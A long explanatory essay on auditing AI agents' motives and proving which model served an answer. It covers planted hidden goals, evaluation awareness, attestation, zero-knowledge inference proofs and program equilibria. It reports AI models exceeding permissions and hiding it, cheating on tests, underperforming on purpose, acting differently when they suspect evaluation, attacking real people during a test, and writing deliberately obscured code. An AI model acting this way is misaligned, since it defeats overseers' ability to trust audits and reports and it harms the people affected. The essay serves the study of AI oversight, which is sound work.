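Planted goals may be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect. Many of the AuditBench models readily confessed before their developers trained them not to. A model that acquired a goal by accident might not have had such training, so asking it directly could be enough to reveal the goal.

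A model may also behave badly without having a hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, then hid what it had done. A translation of its internal activity described this as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a separate goal of its own. A potential ally would need to know about this tendency too, but an auditor who searched only for hidden goals could miss it.

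Auditors have traced some unplanned behaviour to its source. Early versions of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another foreign language. The translations suggested that the model had decided, on very little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The translations gave them a hypothesis that they could then confirm by other means. A hidden motive would be harder to confirm if no single batch of training data had caused it.

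### When the subject suspects a test

An audit of behaviour is informative only if the subject behaves much as it would at other times, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

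A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting differently because of it. An honest model might well mention that a task looks artificial. But suspicion does seem to affect behavior. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of AI models. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed signs that the models suspected a test, and fewer when the researchers added such signs.

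Anthropic looked for this effect by examining internal activity. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that suspicion of a test appeared to shape a significant choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the audit's results for the effect of the model's suspicion.

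An audit can be accurate even if a model often suspects it is being tested, provided it suspects this equally often in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it has the chance and does not suspect a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time everywhere, it misbehaves 4% of the time everywhere, so the audit is accurate. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during audits but only 10% of the time in ordinary use, auditors see it misbehave 4% of the time, while users see it misbehave 90% of the time. Auditors therefore need to know how much more often a model suspects a test during audits than at other times.

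Even in the second case, repeated tests might catch the model. If its suspicions came and went at random, the chance of at least one lapse in 100 tests would be

1 − 0.96<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.98.

But a model's suspicion that it is being tested is probably correlated across tests. If the same artificial features reveal every test, a hundred tests provide little more evidence than one.

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 tests to sound like requests from real users. In every test, signs of suspicion in Opus 4.6's internal activity fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Developers could also audit real conversations, which contain nothing artificial, but these may rarely give a model a serious opportunity to do harm.

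Another remedy is to detect the suspicion itself. In seven of 16 tests, translations of Opus 4.6's internal activity showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, even though the model never expressed any in writing. The translations also showed suspicion in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The method can miss suspicion that the model puts in writing. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the translations than in the written reasoning, apparently because the researchers translated only 50 points in each long answer.

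Auditors will need methods like this more as models write down less of their thinking. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

Anthropic has seen the same change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a complete explanation of how neural networks work. It now gives more attention to research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it worries that people who read only a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Lindsey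 thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly.

### Why skill is easier to audit than motive

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does much less damage to an audit of its skills than to an audit of its goals. A model that solves a difficult new mathematics problem under supervision can do mathematics, whether or not it knows that it is being tested. In Lachmann and colleagues' crude model of honest signalling, a male could not survive claiming a quality he lacked. A well-designed exam comes close to this, because the only reliable way to pass is to have the skill.

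The exam needs supervision because models sometimes cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five leading models broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, for instance by looking up solutions online. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds. A model can also fail on purpose, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which testers who could only question the models failed to identify the underperforming ones. Deliberate failure is a serious problem for a regulator looking for dangerous skills, but less so for a potential ally, since an agent that wants to be chosen has a strong reason to do its best.

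To pass an audit of its motives, an agent only has to know how a well-meaning agent would behave and do the same until the audit is over. A more skilful agent will usually be better at this, so progress in AI may make good motives harder to demonstrate, even though it makes skill easier to demonstrate.

The inequality for the used-car guarantee explains why. A test of motives offers the agent something it could gain by behaving badly, and an agent with bad motives must give that up to pass. Suppose each temptation is worth 10 units, and betraying an ally later would be worth 1,000. A patient impostor would still gain by resisting 50 temptations. The auditor would need more than 100 to make the imitation unprofitable, and the temptations would have to be real. If the agent can tell that the money in the test is fake, it gives up nothing by refusing it. Agents with good and bad motives then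 behave equally well in the test, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

Bad behaviour during a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real. An audit of motives is therefore more useful for ruling out bad allies than for identifying good ones.

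Reading an agent's internal activity might change this, because the agent would then have to imitate good motives in its thinking as well as its conduct. Nobody yet knows how difficult that would be for an advanced agent. The experiments with planted goals cannot answer this question, because the models had learned to keep quiet about their goals but not to hide them from someone reading their internal activity.

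### What it costs to inspect a motive

A well-meaning model loses nothing by behaving normally during an audit, but its developer has to give the auditors access to the model's internal workings and preferably its training data, which may contain trade secrets. The developer also risks a false accusation, and nobody can estimate that risk without measuring how often auditors accuse harmless models.

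A model with bad motives may have to give up very little to pass a test of its behaviour, particularly if it can recognise the test. Passing an inspection of its internal activity is probably harder, but how much harder is unknown. A dishonest developer could more simply submit a harmless model for the audit and then run a different one.

Checking a model's behaviour takes little computing. In AuditBench, the AI auditor wrote only about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run. Reading internal activity takes far more. Training a translator for Gemma, an open model of moderate size, took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. Translating the activity at every point in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

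Researchers can test the checker by counting how many planted goals it finds. The translator needs a further safeguard because it starts out as a copy of the model under inspection. In principle, it could use innocent-looking wording to pass information to the second copy in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Any of these changes should have disrupted a code that depended on the exact wording, but the second copy still reconstructed the activations almost as well as before.

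## Proving which model ran

Someone who pays for a strong AI model usually cannot tell whether a weaker one is answering. Customers reach these models through an API, which lets their software send a prompt to the seller's computers and get text back. The seller can save money by passing prompts to a smaller model, or to a *quantised* copy of the strong one, which stores its numbers with fewer digits and so needs less hardware. Substitution can also defeat an audit, because the seller can switch models after the auditor has finished.

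### What the answers give away

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply than the developers do, or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested eight models from each of three resellers. Their main test compares answers to a chosen set of questions with those of known models. By this test, 11 of the 24 offerings were not the model advertised. Two of the three offerings sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

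Few of these results are likely to be false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues set up honest and dishonest services of their own, the tool wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed substitutions in 5%. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, wrongly flagged 5% and missed 19%. But these trials covered only three substitutions, each between two distinct models.

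A matching fingerprint is not conclusive evidence of which model ran. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, though one matched only loosely. Yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The tests could not establish the reason for the gap.

Quantised copies are much harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained a classifier to tell their answers from the original model's, but it did no better than guessing. When they mixed the two so that a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy, a statistical test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest seller.

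Tests have improved since then. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random digits, because each model's answers follow a distinctive pattern. With 80 requests, they detected 85% of the services that sent 30% of prompts to a different model, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest ones. These figures exclude about a fifth of the model pairs, many of them closely related models, because the method could not reliably tell them apart.

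Rarer substitutions take more requests to find. Suppose a seller replaces a share ε of its answers, and a share *q* of the replacements contain something the real model would never write. The chance that *m* requests expose at least one is

1 − (1 − ε*q*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If *q* is 50% and the seller replaces 30% of answers, the buyer has a 96% chance of detecting the substitution within 20 requests. If the seller replaces only 3%, the buyer needs more than 200 requests for the same chance.

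The formula holds only if the seller treats test questions like any others. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a seller who recognises them can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheap one, which makes any fixed public list of questions useless. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) therefore proposes writing new everyday questions for each audit. A seller would in effect have to run the real model to match its answers to arbitrary prompts, so cheating would save nothing. The buyer still needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and learns which model the service generally runs, not which one produced a particular answer.

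### Hardware that signs for what it runs

*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware that a particular program is running on it. In the version that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed for AI models, it works roughly like this:

1. The seller loads its software into a protected area of a chip, which the rest of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
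2. The chip computes a *hash* of the software, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone changed a single character of the input. The software then hashes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.
3. The chip signs both hashes, and a newly created public key, with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
4. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with published values.
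5. The buyer encrypts a prompt with the new public key, so that only the attested software can read it.

Without the last step, a seller could attest one machine and send the prompts to another. The comparison in step 4 is also meaningless unless someone has read the software behind the published hash. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the software and its build instructions so that anyone can inspect the software and reproduce the hash, though the weights can stay secret.

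Attestation slows the model only a little. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99. Sellers usually serve many customers at once, so their loss would be closer to 3%.

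With attestation, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could sign false statements or lose control of its keys. People with physical access to the machines have also defeated hardware protections of this kind. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page by the consultancy noze, Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the seller, whose honesty is in doubt, may own the building where the chips are. Attestation is therefore better evidence against tampering by a remote hacker than by a determined owner, unless the machines are somewhere neither the buyer nor the seller controls.

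Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each buyer can rely on whichever one they trust. But the model's weights are then present on every kind of chip, so an attacker who breaks any one kind can steal them.

### Proofs without a trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Here the statement is that a particular model produces a given reply to a given prompt. The seller first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the seller to those weights without revealing them. The seller then runs the model, records the intermediate results, and constructs a proof that each step follows from the one before. The buyer checks the proof using only the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

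The buyer can do this without repeating the computation because errors are easy to expose at random points. The seller encodes its record as polynomials, which satisfy certain equations only if each step is correct. Suppose an honest calculation would give *x*² + 2*x* and a dishonest one gives 3*x*. The two are equal only when *x* is 0 or 1, so a test at almost any other number reveals the difference. In general, two different polynomials with no power higher than *d* agree at *d* points at most. If the test point comes at random from *N* possibilities, the chance of missing an error is at most

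*d*/*N*.

If *d* is a million and *N* is 2<sup>124</sup>, this probability is less than one in 10<sup>31</sup>. A hash of what the seller has already committed to determines the test point, so the seller cannot pick a convenient one.

Proofs for large models became much faster in 2026. In November, researchers at Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open model from Meta. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 1,000 in about nine seconds. The seller also spends 39 minutes preparing a commitment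 that covers roughly 16 million requests.

That speed depends on proving many requests together. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method that happens to share the model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. The proof covers the whole reply, including how the model chose each word, while a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token by default. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and an observer could reconstruct secret weights from about 20,000 of them, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

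| | Attested H100 | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 3 8B | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Burden on the seller | 3 to 15% less output | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time | 41 to 50 times the usual computing time |
| Size of proof | A short signed message | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | Almost none | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
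| Keeps weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relies on the chip's maker | Yes | No | No |

Random checks could make these proofs practical. Suppose a buyer asks for proofs of one answer in 100, chosen at random after the seller has delivered them all. If each proof takes 72 times the GPU time of the answer itself, the proofs would add 72% to the seller's total GPU time, instead of the 7,200% needed to prove every answer. A seller who had used a different model for 300 answers would have a 95% chance of being asked for at least one proof it couldn't give.

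If the weights are public, checking can take far less work. Let one step of the model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*, and let the seller return the result *y*. The buyer picks a secret random list *e* and computes *s* = *eW* in advance. If *y* is correct, then

*e* · *y* = *s* · *x*.

For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this check takes 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million. *Maverick* builds on similar checks. For Llama 4, the buyer stores 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the seller does no extra work. But the buyer must take part in the checking as the answer arrives, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof later.

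### The model that sellers actually run

FlashProve and Sable are also limited because they prove calculations with whole numbers, while sellers normally run models using floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. The rounding can depend on the chip, the software and how many customers the seller is serving at once, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

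These differences add up. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version of Llama chose a different next token from the ordinary model at 7 to 9% of positions. If each token had an independent 7% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of the 192 ordinary replies the FlashProve researchers examined matched completely. An honest seller who runs the ordinary version would therefore fail a strict check. The seller can switch to the whole-number version, or the buyer can accept a check that allows some deviation, which leaves more room for cheating.

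Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this choice by proving random samples of the ordinary computation, with a small allowance for rounding. If a seller gets a share σ of the work wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − σ)<sup>*k*</sup>. When half the work is wrong, 40 samples reduce this to about one in a trillion. However, a cheat could construct proof after proof in private and publish the first one that passes. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, which requires 105 samples:

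2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>.

More than half of the samples are needed only because the attacker may have a great deal of computing power. Song's default guarantee applies only to sellers who get at least half of the work wrong, and stricter settings need more samples. A prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from ready for the largest models.

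### One inspection for many buyers

Schnabl and colleagues use attestation to connect an audit to the model that people later use. The developer encrypts the model and sends it to a protected chip. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the program that marks the answers. Neither sees what the other sent. The chip runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. This statement goes into a public log.

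When a customer uses the model, the software on the seller's chip hashes the weights again and stops if the hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. The developer cannot pass the audit with one model and serve another unless it defeats the hardware. One audit can then be enough for every customer, just as it can cover every copy of an agent, and each customer only has to check a signature.

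The same arrangement could reassure a company that lets an AI auditor see its trade secrets, because each session starts with empty memory and has no permanent storage. The company would still have to check that the auditor's verdict could not reveal those secrets.

The prototype shows that this is possible but still expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three standard tests on a quantised copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Because their protected hardware used CPUs, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the unquantised model on an unprotected GPU. The H100 measurements suggest that most of this gap would disappear on newer hardware.

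Updates are a more lasting problem, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer prove that one model is a quantised copy of another, so that an audit of the copy can stand for an audit of the original. But the copy scored 51% on a test of general knowledge and the original scored 59%, partly because the two ran with different settings. A model can derive from another and still behave differently, so a buyer with much at stake should insist on an audit of the exact version in use.

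### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither method shows that an audit measured the right thing. A chip can correctly certify that a model scored 95% on a poor test. A score for hidden goals would be no more reliable than the search that produced it, and such searches still miss many goals researchers plant.

A proof also covers only the computation it describes. Song lists several things it does not cover, including whether the results of a web search or other tool are true and any text written by a second model, such as a summary of the first one's reasoning. A seller could run the audited model faithfully and let an unaudited program decide which prompts it gets or what happens to its answers.

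An agent that wants allies can prove that a harmless model wrote its messages, but it could still have another model planning a betrayal on a different machine. To rule that out, the agent would have to account for all the hardware it controls. A partner could reduce the risk by letting only the attested program use the money or equipment they share. Attested machines might enforce a contract in the same way.

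### Forgers with better mathematics

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for a cheat to solve. A forger who could fake a chip's signature would not need the chip. Nor would they have to break every part of the system, since they can choose the easiest:

cost of faking = min(cost of breaking the cryptography, cost of compromising a chip, cost of exploiting a software bug).

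All three depend on who is attacking. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model worked for about 60 hours. HAWK was only a candidate for a new standard, so no working system was at risk.

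In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies now intend to move their systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They are not publishing their methods, and the statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether any attestation has become easier to forge.

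FlashProve and Sable rely on hashes, as does one of the NIST standards, which is mildly reassuring even though the hash functions differ. Some older proof systems use elliptic curves instead, which keeps proofs short. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a 183 kB proof from one such system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. One reason to accept FlashProve's larger proofs is that they don't depend on elliptic curves, which quantum computers are expected to break.

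A system of proofs is particularly vulnerable when one agent secretly discovers a cheaper way to forge them. Suppose that passing as a trusted partner is worth 10 million dollars, and that forging the proof would cost most agents a billion. Forgery would cost them more than they gained, so the inequality from the used-car market holds and everyone can rely on the proof. If one agent then finds a way to forge it for a million, the inequality fails for that agent alone. Its partners have no reason to suspect this, so they keep trusting a proof that no longer excludes the agent best able to exploit them.

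OpenAI and Anthropic note that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The strength of this evidence depends on who has tried, so decades of failure by human mathematicians may be weak evidence that an agent far better at mathematics would also fail. A weaker agent dealing with a stronger one should allow for this, and could ask for two proofs based on unrelated mathematics, which a forger would have to break separately.

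Better attackers could eventually make the surviving schemes more trustworthy. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world is already choosing new standards. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which these standards could rest. Agents would then have to return to physical inspection and to signals that are hard to fake for reasons that don't depend on those problems.

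### The price of proof

Attestation reduces an honest seller's output by a few per cent. A zero-knowledge proof takes about 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time, though checking only a random sample of answers would lower the average time per answer. Sellers can keep their weights secret with either method.

An agent that recognises the test questions can cheat with almost no effort if the test checks only its answers. Faking an attestation requires compromising a chip, its maker or a signature scheme, and faking a zero-knowledge proof requires breaking the underlying cryptography or finding a bug. Nobody can reliably quantify how hard these attacks are without knowing how capable the cheating agent is.

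A buyer can check a signature almost instantly and a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. The original audit takes much more work, but buyers can share one audit.

The maker of an attested chip would risk its reputation with a false signature, but a buyer might never learn of one. With a zero-knowledge proof, buyers check the proof themselves and have to trust only the software. FlashProve has a fast checking program and a slow one. Its developers used a proof assistant, which verifies mathematical arguments mechanically, to show that the slow program accepts only statements their security theorem covers. The fast program has no such guarantee, but the two programs agreed on every test proof.

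## Programs that read each other's code

Attestation can prove which program an agent is running, but a partner also needs to know what that program will do. Game theorists have studied an ideal case in which each agent lets a program decide for it, and the programs can read each other's code before acting. A readable program is a verifiable commitment because it fixes how its owner will respond and the other side can check it. Researchers usually test the idea on a game in which ordinary promises are worthless.

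### A promise that costs nothing to break

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment, and only once, whether to cooperate or defect. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for defecting | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

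Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because a player who plans to defect can make the promise just as easily as an honest one. Even if both players meant what they said, each would gain 2 by breaking their word at the last moment.

Each player could instead submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. In a *program equilibrium*, no player could do better by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that players can cooperate in such an equilibrium if both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. At least two other researchers had found this program in the 1980s.

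If both players submit this program, each earns 3. If one submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other player's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1. A player can't fake a match, because only an identical program matches, and that program would cooperate.

The weakness of this design is that harmless differences make the programs defect. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a stray comment in the code is enough. An extra space would have the same effect, as would rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". The players must in effect agree on the exact text beforehand, and two communities with different conventions would never cooperate with each other.

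A program that checks its opponent's code for particular words, rather than for an exact match, is easy to exploit. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries used this kind of check. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

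### Searching for a proof of cooperation

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The task is well defined because logicians can translate a statement about what a program does into a statement about numbers.

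Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots do not get stuck, even though each has to establish the other's choice before making its own. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove the sentence "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. This is less obvious than it sounds, because no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that everything it proves is true.

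Let *A* stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* for "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □*A* mean that *A* has a proof. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*.
2. A proof that both cooperate would also prove each half separately, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. The system can prove line 2 just from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".
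4. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the outcome depends on which prophecy the programs use. Suppose two programs instead defect if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same four steps then lead both to defect, even though cooperation is their default.

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself that are written with different spacing or in another programming language. No program can exploit it, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will too. A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but Critch showed that the argument still works if each program considers only proofs up to some sufficiently large length, which can differ between the two programs.

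However, FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass this test, but a program that always cooperates fails it.

It isn't clear that exploiting a program that always cooperates is wise. Oesterheld told Filan that a player might choose at random between submitting such a program and submitting one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A program that exploited the first would then lose out whenever it met the second.

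The more serious difficulty is finding the proofs. FairBot suits short programs with a clear structure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### Simulating the other program

A simpler way to predict a program is to run it. But if two programs each run the other and copy its move, each simulation starts another, and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate, with a small probability ε, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that move.

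When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them happens to cooperate outright. Each program further up the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

An unconditional defector can gain only from the outright cooperation. It earns 5 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time:

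5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating whenever ε is below one half.

A more subtle cheat defects only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *c*, the simulating program cooperates with probability *r* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and the cheat earns

1 − *c* + (4 − *c*)*r*.

With ε at 0.4, a program that defects one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than an honest one. Removing this incentive also requires ε to be no more than one third. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, so ε can be as high as two thirds.

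Smaller values of ε give better protection but require more computing:

| ε | An unconditional defector earns | The simulating program earns against it | Average number of simulations when two simulating programs meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 99 |

Filan objects in the interview that most of that computation achieves nothing. Oesterheld replies that software could detect the pattern in advance and give the answer directly.

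The simulating program doesn't need to understand how its opponent works, so it can deal with code that nobody understands. But it does need the opponent to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In the mathematical model the opponent always does, because it receives the same input in both. A real AI system might notice a wrong date or a missing network connection, cooperate whenever it suspected a simulation, and defect otherwise. The same problem undermines tests of language models that can tell when they are being tested.

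Agents built by strangers may use different designs, so it matters whether the designs are compatible. Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. This works because the simulating program copies FairBot's moves and so behaves much like another FairBot. PrudentBot can also cooperate with them if it accepts a proof that its opponent would *probably* defect against a defector, since the simulating program always has a small chance of cooperating. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves still do not cooperate with any of these programs.

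### Language models as authors and readers

People wrote the early programs by hand, but language models can now write and read them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. The games lasted several rounds, which makes cooperation easier than in the one-shot version because a program can also respond to its opponent's earlier moves.

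The researchers first gave 12 models the code of 239 human-written strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involved chance.

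Accuracy of 88% could be enough for programs to earn more by cooperating than by defecting. Suppose a reader cooperates with programs it judges to be cooperative, defects against the rest, and correctly judges 88% of cooperators and 88% of defectors. A program that defects then earns 5 when it fools the reader and 1 when it does not, an average of 1.48. A program that cooperates earns 3 when the reader judges it correctly and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.64. Cooperating earns more on average as long as the reader is right more than 71% of the time.

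But nobody wrote those 239 strategies to mislead a language model. A cheating program that fooled the reader 41% of the time would do as well as an honest one. Better models will probably read code more accurately, but they will also write more deceptive code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. The agents all ran on one model, Kimi K2, and could rewrite their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponent where it helped. All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the others, but the researchers describe the exploitation as moderate.

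One deceptive agent, playing a game about collecting coins on a grid, planned to predict its opponent's next move. It planned to hide this by adding a decoy function and giving the real functions bland names. The finished program had the bland names but not the decoy. An inspector would have had to work out what the code did, because the function names revealed little.

The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. The results are therefore better evidence about repeated dealings than about a single encounter, where agents can rely only on reading the code.

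A smaller experiment tested whether models could overcome the weakness of exact copying. The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. Pairs of programs written without coordination cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten games of 20 rounds. After rounds in which both cooperated, the programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that small differences in text need not prevent cooperation. However, one model wrote all the programs, and its instructions suggested cooperating at the start.

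In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues used a similar approach to train agents. They had o4-mini read the partner's policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) as code, write a policy in response, and revise it using error messages and scores from trial runs. Pairs of agents reached the best outcome in three simple coordination games, including one where each player could lose 30 points for a mismatch. In a harder game, where two agents had to gather food together, the results fluctuated and got worse in the later stages.

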